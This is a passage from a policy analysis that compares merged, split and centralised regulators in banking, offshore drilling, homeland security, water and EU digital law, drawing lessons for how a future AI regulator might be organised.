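CSBS's most important point for AI concerned the largest banks. It claimed that federal regulators had never taken formal enforcement action against the biggest banks that taxpayers rescued in the financial crisis. It also quoted the minutes of a November 2008 FDIC meeting about saving Citigroup. Citigroup's rating for access to cash was still a middling 3, even though its main federal regulator was close to having to shut Citigroup's national banks for lack of funds.

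The banks in the rotation were small. In 1996, those that the Federal Reserve shared with states had average assets of about $160 million, and those that the FDIC shared averaged about $95 million. Federal examiners risk little by downgrading such a bank, and they are far from the interests of a small town. They are closer to the interests of Citigroup, whose collapse would have been a national disaster. The leading AI companies are more like Citigroup, so a national AI regulator might be strict with a small software company and lenient with the firms that matter most.

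### Euro-area banks under the European Central Bank

European governments moved oversight in the opposite direction from Dodd-Frank. In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) became the direct supervisor of the euro area's largest banks, while national authorities kept direct supervision of the others.

In *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking*, Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues (2019) studied the change using credit registers from 15 countries, some outside the euro area, from June 2012 to December 2017. These official databases record loans from particular banks to particular companies. The study found that ECB supervision led banks to lend less to companies with high credit risk and more to companies that had not missed loan payments. The effect was strongest among banks in countries under financial stress. ECB supervision therefore seems to have changed who received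 loans, rather than simply reducing lending to everyone.

*Centralised or decentralised banking supervision?* used a different method and found a similar result. Among 746 European banks between 2011 and 2018, those under the ECB reduced their credit risk compared with those under national supervisors. Because the ECB took over the larger banks, both studies depend on how well they separate the effect of the new supervisor from the effect of bank size.

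The reason for the improvement is less clear. An early version of the credit-register study attributed it to the ECB's larger and better staff rather than to a change in supervisors' incentives. By October 2020, Altavilla and colleagues were emphasizing the quality of each country's institutions and the importance of very large banks to the whole financial system, rather than the capture of supervisors by locally large banks. *Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking* (2024) still considered staff, incentives and national institutions as possible mechanisms. Researchers using this kind of detailed loan data have therefore found it easier to show that ECB supervision changed lending than to determine whether the ECB's resources or its distance from the banks was responsible.

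*Supranational supervision* provides more direct evidence of local bias. It compares capital requirements for loans to the same company and finds that the ECB required banks to hold more capital than local supervisors did. Local supervisors had treated larger banks more favourably, and the ECB removed that advantage.

The change also had a drawback, because the banks' own risk models became less informative. Suppose a bank has lent to a furniture maker for 20 years and knows that the owner always repays, even when the accounts look poor. A supervisor who applies the same standard everywhere may make it harder for the bank to use that knowledge in its risk model. An AI regulator that made every developer use one standard safety test could similarly discourage developers from reporting what they learned from their own, more relevant tests.

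As in the American case, local overseers remained involved. The ECB supervises large banks through teams that include national staff, so its record is that of a central authority working with local inspectors.

### Pollution monitors that reported straight to the centre

China's central government judged city leaders partly on air quality, but the cities supplied the readings. In an anti-pollution campaign that began in 2013, the central government had cities install automatic monitors that sent data directly to it.

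Cities switched to automatic monitoring on different days, so Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, could measure earlier cheating by comparing readings just before and just after each switch. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. The air can't have become a third dirtier overnight in city after city, so the jump mostly reflects pollution that the old readings had left out. If the automatic readings were accurate, the cities had been hiding about a quarter of the pollution.

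The central government made this gain by taking the reporting away from people who would suffer from honest figures, and it didn't need better inspectors to do so. Distance from local interests therefore explains much of the improvement, and technology made it possible. Ordinary people benefited too. Greenstone and colleagues found that online searches for face masks and air filters increased after the switch, which suggests that people had been protecting themselves too little because the figures were wrong.

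Axbard and Deng found in *Informed Enforcement* that the monitors led local officials to increase enforcement against local firms and better choose which ones to target. Centralising the information helped even though enforcement remained local. An AI regulator could similarly receive incident logs directly from a developer's systems, without waiting for the developer to write a report.

But cities could still cheat by interfering with the equipment. Officials sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and took it out when the readings became suspiciously low. In 2016 the central government therefore transferred the stations from the cities to six private firms. The government lacked the specialist staff to run nearly 1,500 stations itself, according to *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026). It paid the firms from central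 funds and assigned each one cities in several provinces, so that they would not grow close to local officials.

Cities got around this by giving the firms other work. Before the reform, a city had a 12.5% chance of having awarded a contract to the firm that would run its monitors. Afterwards, that chance rose by 16.6 percentage points. The increase appeared in cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted, but not in those whose leaders were too old.

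After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, but satellite measurements of the same air did not fall. Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion in these cities undid between 65% and 130% of any improvement from the reform. Officials also took less enforcement action over air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a station than against firms further away.

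Laffont and Martimort's theory predicts this kind of deal. The central government chose the monitors, paid them and wrote their contracts, but it did not stop them from doing other business with the cities. A central AI regulator that relied on private auditors would run the same risk if those auditors could sell consulting to the developers they audited.

Fisman and colleagues could detect the collusion only because satellites gave them a second set of measurements that neither the cities nor the monitoring firms controlled, though these were much less precise than the readings from the ground.

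## What happened when governments merged regulators, and when they split them again?

The studies of advisers, banks and Chinese cities compared many similar cases before and after a change in oversight. Governments usually reorganise the regulators of a whole industry at once, which leaves researchers with no comparison group. Official inquiries partly make up for this, and Britain and the United States have published them on a financial regulator, an offshore drilling bureau and a security department. England is now planning to merge its water regulators.

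### Britain's Financial Services Authority

In May 1997 Britain's new Labour government announced that one body would regulate almost the whole financial industry, replacing nine. The Bank of England had supervised banks, a government department had supervised insurers, and other organisations, some of them run by the industry, had covered stockbrokers, fund managers and financial advisers. The new Financial Services Authority (FSA) took over bank supervision in 1998 and had its full legal powers by December 2001.

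The main argument for the merger was that the firms had already merged. A bank might also sell insurance and pensions, and each of its regulators saw only part of the business, while a single regulator could see all of it. But the reform also took bank supervision away from the Bank of England, which still lent to banks in an emergency. The Bank therefore lost the full and timely information that Fraccaroli counts as an advantage of supervision by a central bank.

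Northern Rock, the country's fifth-largest mortgage lender, needed such a loan in 2007. Scoop's *UK Financial Services Authority Admits Failings* (2008), the text of an American diplomatic cable, explains that the bank had grown through short-term borrowing from other banks rather than relying on depositors. When banks stopped lending to one another that August, Northern Rock had to turn to the Bank of England. Customers queued to withdraw their savings in September, and the government nationalised the bank the following February.

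About eighteen months before the crisis, an FSA panel decided that Northern Rock needed only the lightest supervision. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, the panel extended the time between major reviews of the bank from two years to three.

The FSA's internal auditors later found four failings in its supervision of Northern Rock. 4NI's *FSA Admits 'Failings' Over Northern Rock* (2008) reports that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers hard enough about the weakness of its business model as markets changed, that senior staff had not properly checked the supervisors' work, and that too few people had worked on the bank. The fourth failing was that the FSA had not made full use of the risk information it already had. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* adds that nobody had kept records of some key meetings.

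The unused information weakens the case for the merger. A single regulator may receive more information about each firm, but that only helps if someone combines it and acts on it.

The merger had also left the rescue of a failing bank to three authorities, the FSA, the Bank of England and the Treasury. In 2004 they identified gaps in their ability to handle such a failure but did not treat closing them as a priority, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*. Each could have assumed that another would take the lead.

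The Financial Services Authority (FSA) largely investigated itself. Its paper *The FSA's supervisory enhancement programme* explains that senior executives commissioned the audit and that the report went to a committee of the FSA's board, then to the full board. The public got a summary. The board also reaffirmed its "principles-based" approach, which gave a firm's own directors the main responsibility for running it safely. Langton (2008) reported in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* that the chief executive, Hector Sants, admitted the supervision of Northern Rock had not been acceptable but said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome.

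In January 2008, the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported that the Financial Services Authority (FSA) had systematically failed in its duty to ensure that Northern Rock didn't endanger the financial system. The managing director responsible for supervising retail firms left the FSA at the end of April.

The FSA promised more staff and closer supervision of important firms, but the government elected in 2010 abolished it. Since April 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has checked whether banks and insurers are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets, so large banks answer to both regulators.

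Britain divided the work by job instead of going back to separate regulators for banks, insurers and stockbrokers. A supervisor worried about a bank's cash therefore no longer competes for staff with colleagues handling complaints about mis-sold insurance. Nobody can tell how much safer this made banks, because Britain also passed new laws for winding up failing banks, and new international standards required banks to hold more capital.

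The FSA's accounts do not show how much a merger saves either. The government added the sale of mortgages and general insurance to the FSA's responsibilities in 2004 and 2005, so its costs would have risen even if the merger had saved money.

### The Minerals Management Service

In 1982 the US Department of the Interior created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) after congressional hearings about inefficiency offshore. The MMS leased federal seabed to oil companies, inspected their rigs and collected royalties, the government's share of the value of the oil and gas. Congress and the department hoped a single bureau would manage the seabed and its revenue more efficiently.

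These jobs conflicted. If an inspector stops a well for a week because of a faulty valve, the company produces less oil and the government collects less money. A bureau known for stopping wells may also get lower bids for its next leases. This can affect an inspector's work even without a bribe if his boss is judged by how much oil companies produce.

On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and oil poured into the sea for almost three months.

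A presidential commission reported in January 2011 that the MMS had lacked money, training and engineering expertise, and that the pursuit of revenue had come to dominate its work. It described the causes of the disaster as systemic and called for changes in both industry and government. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order from July 2026, says instead that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed companies' operational failures, not the way the MMS was organised.

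Both accounts could be right about the facts they emphasise. BP and its contractors made the decisions that led to the blowout. But safety regulators exist because companies sometimes make dangerous decisions, and the MMS did not stop these.

The bureau's director left within six weeks of the explosion. BP faced far heavier consequences than anyone in government. In 2012 it pleaded guilty to charges that included the manslaughter of the 11 workers, and it later agreed to pay about $20 billion to settle claims by the federal government and five states.

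The Interior Secretary began to dismantle the MMS in May 2010. The department moved royalty collection to a separate office and in 2011 split the remaining work between two bureaus. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing and environmental reviews, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement inspected rigs and enforced the rules.

The interior secretary ordered the split into two bureaus months before the presidential commission reported. *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a press release from the campaign group NRDC, wrongly credits the commission with recommending the two bureaus. The commission went further and recommended a safety agency whose head would serve a fixed term and so be harder for politicians to push aside. The department did not create such an agency.

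In 2026 the department decided to recombine leasing and safety regulation. It announced the plan in April, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on 10 July (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The new Marine Minerals Administration takes over all the work of both bureaus, while the royalty office stays separate to avoid conflicts of interest. The department therefore treats collecting money from oil companies, but not leasing the seabed to them, as a conflict with policing their safety.

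The department wants the merger partly to save money. The two bureaus have separate executives, computer systems and support staff, even though they already share offices in New Orleans, Anchorage and elsewhere. A merged bureau could spend the savings on inspectors. Together the bureaus carry out more than 12,000 inspections a year.

But the government has also proposed to cut the bureaus' combined staff by 20%, according to the Office of Rep. Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*. Huffman and other Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, whether the department was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety. If accidents increase, it will be hard to tell whether the merger or the staff cuts caused them.

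The safety rules written after 2010 remain in force, including those on blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well in an emergency. The order gives the new administration's director nine months to settle its structure and a year to report on safety inspections.

The merger changes who settles disagreements. Suppose a safety official wants to shut down a platform and a leasing official objects. Before the merger, the heads of two bureaus might have had to take the dispute to an assistant secretary, which would have left a trail for investigators. After it, a single director can settle the dispute internally, and outsiders may never learn that the safety official wanted a shutdown.

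The United States had earlier split an agency that both promoted an industry and regulated its safety. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission encouraged companies to build nuclear power stations and also licensed those stations. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

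Changing the structure did not immediately change how people worked. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission and kept their old habits.

### The Department of Homeland Security

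The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) mostly guards borders, screens airline passengers and responds to disasters, rather than regulating companies. But its history shows how a merger can affect the accountability of the merged body, because Congress combined the agencies without combining its own oversight of them.

President George W. Bush signed the law creating the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in November 2002, fourteen months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The department brought together parts of 22 organisations, including the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The government hoped that these agencies would share information and that one cabinet secretary would answer for protecting the country.

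The House and Senate each created a homeland security committee but left the old committees' powers in place, as Michael McCaul (2014), then the Republican chairman of the House committee, noted in a statement to a House subcommittee. More than 90 committees and subcommittees now claim some authority over the Department of Homeland Security, according to Good Authority's *There's just one Department of Homeland Security*. By contrast, each chamber oversees the Departments of Defense and State mainly through one lead committee per department, plus a subcommittee that controls its funding.

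In 2004, the 9/11 Commission asked Congress to create a "single, principal point of oversight and review" (O'Hara 2015, *Turf Wars*). Good Authority lists this as the commission's only major recommendation that nobody has carried out.

Critics often complain that answering Congress wastes the department's time. In 2009 this work took the equivalent of 66 employees working all year, or about one in 3,000 of the department's more than 200,000 employees.

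A bigger problem is that no one in Congress is responsible for the whole department. The committee that oversees the Coast Guard can ask why a patrol boat was late, but it is in a poor position to ask whether that agency's money would do more good at airports. When several committees make conflicting requests, officials can also choose which ones to take seriously.

Congress also found it hard to pass laws for the department. In 2017 The Daily Signal reported that a House committee was working on the first bill to reauthorise the whole department since its creation. Such a bill lets Congress review what an agency does and change its powers. The House passed the bill, but the Senate never did.

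Congress could still respond to a disaster that everyone could see. FEMA was an independent agency whose director could go straight to the president until it moved into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2003. There it was one of many units in a department focused on terrorism, and it lost some of its disaster preparedness work. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, help arrived slowly, and FEMA's director, Michael Brown, resigned two weeks after the storm.

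House and Senate committees investigated the response and published long, critical reports. In 2006 Congress partly reversed the merger for FEMA, the agency that had suffered most from it. Congress gave FEMA back its preparedness work, limited the secretary's power to reorganise it, and allowed its head to advise the president directly in an emergency.

Reformers mostly want fewer committees. The Heritage Foundation's *Stopping the Chaos* proposed six, three in each chamber. The Atlantic Council (2020) proposed that one committee in each chamber write the laws for the whole department. The existing committees have little reason to agree, because they would lose power. Instead, in 2017 and 2021, they signed agreements on how to coordinate.

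Fewer committees might not always produce better oversight. A transport committee knows about shipping, while a homeland security committee might ask the Coast Guard only about smuggling and terrorism. If two committees had all the authority, the Department of Homeland Security would also have fewer people to win over. But when 90 committees each oversee a small part, the department as a whole can lack an effective overseer. Congress could repeat this mistake if it merged several agencies' work on AI but left each committee in charge of the piece it had before.

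### England's plan for one water regulator

England sold its regional water companies to investors in 1989 and gave several regulators authority over them. Ofwat limits customers' bills, the Environment Agency polices pollution, the Drinking Water Inspectorate checks tap water, and Natural England looks after protected natural sites. The Independent Water Commission (2025), a government review led by Sir Jon Cunliffe, proposed moving the water work of all four into one regulator. The government quickly announced that it would abolish Ofwat.

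The Independent Water Commission considered closer cooperation and partial mergers before deciding on a full one. It argued that no existing regulator could form an overall view of a water company. The regulators sometimes duplicated one another's enforcement, yet nobody properly checked the condition of pipes and treatment works.

The Environment Agency and the Drinking Water Inspectorate also set requirements that determine much of a water company's spending, while Ofwat decides how much of that spending customers must pay for. Suppose the Environment Agency tells a company to improve a sewage works at a cost of £40 million, but Ofwat thinks £30 million is enough. If the works later overflows, the company can blame Ofwat, and each regulator can blame the other. A single regulator would have to decide both what the company must do and what customers should pay for it.

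In the commission's call for evidence, 93% of those who answered rated the regulatory framework poor or very poor, although people angry about sewage are more likely to respond. The Office for Environmental Protection, which checks whether public bodies obey environmental law, had concluded in December 2024 that the environment department, the Environment Agency and Ofwat had all broken the law in how they dealt with sewage overflows.

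Having several regulators therefore provided little redundancy. They could all fail on the same problem, partly because they relied heavily on data from the companies. A separate watchdog with a different job found the failure.

The number of regulators may not have caused the pollution. The Independent Water Commission counted more than 100 pieces of legislation that affect water, and it heard that a lack of money had reduced river monitoring. The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (EFRA) Committee found that companies had failed to reduce pollution for years while complying with the rules. A single regulator with the same rules and funding would have the same problems.

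A merger could also damage the parts of a system that work. The EFRA Committee's *Reforming the water sector* (2026) describes drinking water as one of the few areas that work relatively well, and the committee wants the new regulator to preserve the best of the existing inspectorate. The trade union Unison fears that the regulator will lose specialist jobs, according to the Morning Star's *New water 'super-regulator' must retain specialist roles, Unison says*.

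Ofwat's chief executive stepped down in August 2025. Ministers said Ofwat would keep operating until its replacement was ready, so a regulator the government has publicly condemned must retain its staff and discipline companies that expect to outlast it. In *Water reform*, Gill and Haile (2025) warn that governments often underestimate the work of setting up and abolishing public bodies, and that this transition means running one system while building another.

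The merger has taken longer than promised, so the four existing regulators still do the work. In July 2025 ministers said they would introduce a bill "early in this parliament". The government set out its plans in a white paper in January 2026, and in November the Cabinet Office's *Government unveils shift towards public control of vital utilities* gave 2027 as the date for the bill. On 2 December the Liberal Democrats, an opposition party, said the environment secretary should resign if the bill did not appear by the end of the year.

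The EFRA Committee supports the merger only tentatively. The new regulator would work much more closely with companies than Ofwat has, which could help it understand them but could also increase the risk of regulatory capture. The committee wants strict rules on hiring from water companies, audits by the environment department, independent analysis from regional bodies, and a say in appointing the regulator's leaders. It wants the new rules in place by 2030, five years after the commission reported. An AI regulator that took five years to set up would start out overseeing models very different from those it was designed for.

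England has already gained some of the merger's benefits without merging its water regulators. In November 2026 the regulators published their first joint report, which pools their data on each company. Defra, the environment department, says in its press release *Water bosses must not be rewarded for failure by another name* that this will stop a failing company from pointing to a good score from one regulator while doing badly with another.

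The government is also adding outside checks. CCW, the consumer body for water, says it will become a Water Watchdog that can demand action from both companies and the regulator. The water minister, Hardy (2026), announced in the statement *Regional water councils* that local leaders would set up eight councils to influence planning in their river basins. If these bodies get real powers, the reform could make companies more accountable to the central regulator and the regulator itself more accountable.

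Other plans could weaken the regulator's independence. The government wants to remove the legal limits on its ownership of shares in the large water companies, which are now 3% or less, according to Defra's *Pathway to stronger public control of the water industry revealed*. It also plans to move powers from public bodies that operate at a distance from ministers into government departments. The Independent Water Commission had said the regulation of bills must stay as independent of government as it is now. If the government bought a struggling company, ministers would have a financial interest in it while also influencing its regulator.

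### Size and conflicting jobs

These cases include two kinds of failure, and each needs its own remedy. An organisation can become so large or busy that its leaders stop paying attention to something important. It can also have two jobs that give it a reason to do one badly.

The MMS had fewer than 2,000 employees, so size can't explain its failure. The commission thought it needed better engineers, and more money would have let it hire them. But an MMS of any size would still have collected royalties from wells it might need to shut down.

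The FSA's failure with Northern Rock looks more like inattention. It did not earn more money when the bank took risks, and the audit found too few staff, poor records and managers who did not check the work. The FSA's many responsibilities made this more likely, since a regulator of thousands of firms has to decide which ones to leave alone for three years. Better management, which was the FSA's own plan, might have solved the problem without a split. The failure is therefore weaker evidence against merged regulators than the FSA's abolition suggests.

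FEMA suffered from the size of DHS and its competing priorities. The department's leaders focused mostly on terrorism, though DHS gained nothing from slow disaster relief. Giving FEMA more protection inside the department was easier than breaking up DHS, but the change came only after a catastrophe exposed the problem.

The water regulators have a third kind of difficulty, because the public wants both cleaner rivers and lower bills, and someone has to choose between them. Merging the regulators gives that choice to one organisation, which can then be made to explain its decision. But a disagreement that two regulators might have argued out in public may instead be settled in an internal meeting. That makes the EFRA Committee's demand for fully transparent decisions more important for a merged regulator than for separate ones.

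Separating conflicting jobs works only if the two bodies are independent of each other. The 2010 reform put offshore leasing and safety in separate bureaus, but both reported to the same assistant secretary, who served a president with his own plans for oil production. The conflict remained, one level up. A safety agency with its own budget and a head on a fixed term would have been better insulated from it.

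Governments can also bring back a conflict of interest without merging regulators. Britain's financial regulators must now consider international competitiveness and economic growth as a secondary objective, and Ofwat and the Environment Agency must consider growth too. These duties are weaker than the MMS's responsibility for royalties because they rank below the regulators' main purposes, but firms can cite them against any strict rule a regulator proposes.

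The same question arises for AI. The EU's AI Office, for example, both promotes and polices the technology. An AI regulator that also ran a government's programme to attract data centres would have a reason to overlook safety failures at the companies building them. The government could remove that conflict by giving the programme to another department, without dividing safety oversight among several regulators.

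### What four cases cannot prove

Regulators become the subject of long official reports when something goes wrong, so a collection of such cases makes reorganised regulators look worse than they are. Ofcom, for example, replaced five British broadcasting and communications regulators in 2003, and no disaster has led the government to break it up. The Independent Water Commission cited Ofcom as an example of a regulator whose broad responsibilities match the broad businesses it oversees.

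Disasters are also too rare to show whether a reform worked. Suppose a blowout on the scale of Deepwater Horizon would happen in American waters about once every 30 years, whoever regulated drilling. The chance of getting through the 16 years from 2010 to 2026 without another would be nearly 60%, so the absence of one is only weak evidence that splitting the MMS helped. Ten years without a disaster under the merged administration would be equally weak evidence for the merger, since the chance of that would be about 70% anyway.

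Smaller events, such as fires, gas leaks and injuries, happen often enough to compare. The Department of the Interior could publish their rates for each year before and after the merger, alongside the number of inspectors and the amount of drilling. But companies report many of these accidents themselves, so a rise might mean only that a stricter regulator had persuaded them to report more honestly.

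Cihak and Podpiera (2006), in *Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?*, compared the quality of financial supervision across countries, measured by compliance with international standards. They found that countries with fully integrated supervisors had higher-quality supervision of insurance, for example. This supports the idea that a merger can bring a neglected sector up to the standard of a better-supervised one.

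Quintyn, Vega Pansini and Masciandaro (2011), in *The Economic Crisis*, found that countries with unified supervision had been less resilient to the 2008 financial crisis. Bocconi University's *Financial Supervision and Central Banking* reports that involving the central bank made no significant difference, and that the three researchers, like VoxEU, suggested using two agencies instead of one.

The comparison does not show that unified supervision made the crisis worse. Countries with better-governed supervisors and public sectors were also less resilient, and good governance is unlikely to have been the cause. More probably, countries with all these features tended to be rich and to have large, open financial sectors, which exposed them to the crisis that began in the United States.

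The two studies also measure different things. A supervisor can meet every international standard and still fail to question one bank's business model. Cihak and Podpiera published their result a year before Northern Rock collapsed, and Britain's integrated supervisor was already reviewing the bank only every three years.

Merged regulators may also be less unified than they appear. The *International Survey of Integrated Financial Sector Supervision*, a World Bank study of 15 unified agencies, found that most countries had made limited progress in harmonising the rules for different kinds of financial firms. Almost all thought they had done better at aligning the rules for banks and securities companies than those for banks and insurers. Comparisons that count each agency as a single regulator may therefore include some where the old regulators carried on much as before.

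## Does one lead authority work across borders? Europe's experience

England's water companies answer to regulators in one country, while a company that serves the whole European Union (EU) has users in 27, each with its own authorities and courts. If every authority acted alone, the company could face 27 investigations of the same feature and 27 different orders. But if only one acts, people in the other 26 countries depend on an authority that answers to a parliament they can't vote for.

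The EU has tried three ways of dividing oversight. In data protection, the authority in the country where a company has its EU base leads. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the largest online platforms itself. A law passed in 2026 put the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of some AI systems and left the others to national authorities.

### Ireland leads, and the others can outvote it

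The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Under its "one-stop shop" rule, the authority where a company has its main EU base leads every cross-border case about that company. Meta, Google, Apple, TikTok and LinkedIn have their main EU bases in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads their cases. A Spanish user who thinks Instagram has misused her data can complain to Spain's authority, but the DPC leads the investigation.

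The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national authorities, and the lead authority has to follow the board's ruling.

Critics first complained about delay. On the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian campaign group noyb filed complaints that Facebook and Instagram forced users to accept personalised advertising. Ireland announced its decisions on these complaints in January 2023, more than four and a half years later. An inquiry into WhatsApp's privacy information took 33 months.

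The other authorities also thought Ireland was too lenient. Between 2020 and 2023 the board settled nine disputes over draft decisions. Eight concerned Irish drafts, and each time the board made Ireland change something. That count partly reflects how many of the biggest cases Ireland leads, but the size of the changes is harder to explain away:

| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
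| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, privacy information (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook and Instagram, personalised advertising (2023) | €46–59 million | €390 million |
| Meta, transfers of Facebook data to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

In the advertising case, Ireland had also accepted Meta's argument that showing personalised advertisements was part of its contract with users, but the board rejected it.

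Helen Dixon, who ran the DPC until 2024, replied that critics underestimated the work of writing a decision that a very rich company will challenge in court, and that disputes between authorities were part of the GDPR's design. The DPC could also point to its fines, which had reached about €4 billion by early 2026, more than the total for any other country. But in the four cases above, the Irish drafts would have led to fines of at most about €109 million, and the other authorities were responsible for the remaining €1.7 billion. Companies had paid little of the €4 billion by then because they were appealing.

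A larger fine isn't always better. But the DPC has strong local reasons to be lenient, since Ireland depends heavily on these companies for tax revenue and jobs, and regulators from other countries, who don't share those reasons, have corrected it. In 2025 the Irish government appointed a former head of public policy at Facebook Ireland as one of the DPC's three commissioners. The appointment doesn't prove regulatory capture, but it shows why review by regulators from other countries is useful.

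The corrections took time. Ireland sent its WhatsApp draft to the other authorities in December 2020 and announced the final decision nine months later. When Ireland fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, no other authority objected to either draft. Ireland may have learned from the corrections what the board would accept, or those cases may have been less controversial.

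Other authorities can also act in an emergency without waiting for the lead. In July 2023 Norway, which takes part in the GDPR although it is outside the EU, temporarily banned Meta from using the behaviour of people in Norway to personalise the advertisements they saw. Norway fined Meta a million kroner a day for ignoring the ban. In October the board had Ireland extend the ban to every country the GDPR covers.

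In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border cases. From April 2027, a lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. It will also have to tell the other authorities early on what it thinks the main issues are, so that they can disagree before it drafts the decision. The regulation keeps the lead authority and the vote, and mainly changes the timetable.

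### The Commission supervises the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for online platforms on matters such as illegal content and advertising. EU lawmakers negotiated it while the Irish cases were dragging on, and they had the Commission, rather than the host country, supervise any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. National regulators mostly deal with smaller ones. Slaughter and May, a law firm, counts 28 services under the Commission's strictest rules since August 2026, when the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox.

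By early December 2026 the Commission had opened over a dozen cases under the DSA and reached 20 preliminary findings of a breach. According to *Soziale Medien* in the German newspaper inSüdthüringen, it had fined only three companies: the online retailers AliExpress (€550 million) and Temu (€200 million), and the social network X (€120 million). Some cases, including ones against TikTok and large pornography sites, have been running for years.

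Central supervision has not been quick. The Commission opened a case against Meta on 30 April 2024, partly because it suspected that people found it too hard to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram. It made Meta's promises to fix this binding on 30 November 2026, after 31 months, about as long as Ireland took with its WhatsApp case. According to the Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, users had needed between 11 and 20 clicks to make a report and will now need two. Three days after making the promises binding, the Commission published preliminary findings on fraudulent advertisements, another part of the same case, and Meta can still reply before any decision.

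Critics accuse the Commission of hesitating. It answers, much as Ireland did, that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake. Large companies can insist on steps such as reading the file, replying in writing and appealing, and moving cases from Dublin to Brussels has not shortened them. Those steps probably caused some of the delay that critics blamed on Ireland.

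The Commission did gain better evidence, because the DSA makes the largest platforms assess their own risks every year. In the fraud case, the Commission could compare Meta's first four annual reports on each platform and point out that the risk had barely changed, as The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* describes. An authority that waits for complaints would have had to reconstruct those four years.

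Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), national regulators do not have the binding vote they have under the GDPR. Their board advises the Commission on cases but cannot overrule it. If the Commission had proposed fining Meta €50 million and other authorities had thought €225 million was right, they could not have imposed the higher fine.

The Commission also faces different pressures. Ireland had jobs and tax to protect, while the Commission negotiates trade and security with Washington on behalf of all 27 countries. In December 2025, weeks after the fine on X, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the United States. A small country's regulator might find such pressure harder to resist, but any concession the Commission makes applies to the whole EU.

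Courts do check the Commission. In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with Meta and TikTok in their challenge to the fees the Commission charges platforms to fund their supervision. The court ruled that the Commission had set out its method for calculating the fees in the wrong kind of legal act, and gave it up to a year to correct this.

### How the amended AI Act divides the work

The AI Act of 2024 put the Commission in charge of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. For AI systems, the finished products that people use, it followed product safety law, under which each national authority polices what companies sell in its own country. This meant that no single country's authority would take the lead on many of the large technology companies, as Ireland's does under EU data protection law, but 27 authorities might have reached different views of a chatbot sold across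 the EU.

The Digital Omnibus on AI changed this. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and Digital Policy Alert records that the European Parliament passed it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57. It took effect on 27 July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It rewrites Article 75 of the AI Act to make the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of AI systems.

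One group contains systems built on a general-purpose model made by the same company or corporate group. The other contains AI that is, or is part of, a very large platform or search engine under the DSA. ChatGPT belongs to both groups, because OpenAI makes the underlying model and the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, notes that it was the first AI chatbot classified this way.

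Lawmakers left some systems in the first group with national authorities, mostly because a specialist regulator already oversees the field. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator, lists AI in products with their own safety laws, in the courts, and in the work of police, border and financial institutions. The regulation also leaves AI that helps run critical infrastructure with national authorities. The invented cases below show which systems fall under which authority.

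| Case | Who supervises |
|---|---|
| OpenAI sells a tool that ranks job applicants, built on its own model | The AI Office supervises OpenAI |
| A German employer uses that tool | A German authority supervises the employer |
| A Lisbon start-up builds a similar tool on OpenAI's model | A Portuguese authority supervises the tool, and the AI Office the model |
| Google sells a medical scanner that runs on its own model | National authorities supervise the scanner |
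| A developer's own AI helps control a power grid | National authorities supervise it |

A rejected job applicant still faces the problem of many hands, because an office in Brussels oversees the maker of the tool and one in Germany oversees the employer. The Omnibus has centralised oversight of the big developers, but not of everyone who takes part in a decision.

Within its own area, the AI Office can demand documents, order a company to explain its system and preserve data, and fine it. It can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover if the company refuses to cooperate. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices. They have no such power outside the EU, and the leading developers keep most of their staff and records in the United States.

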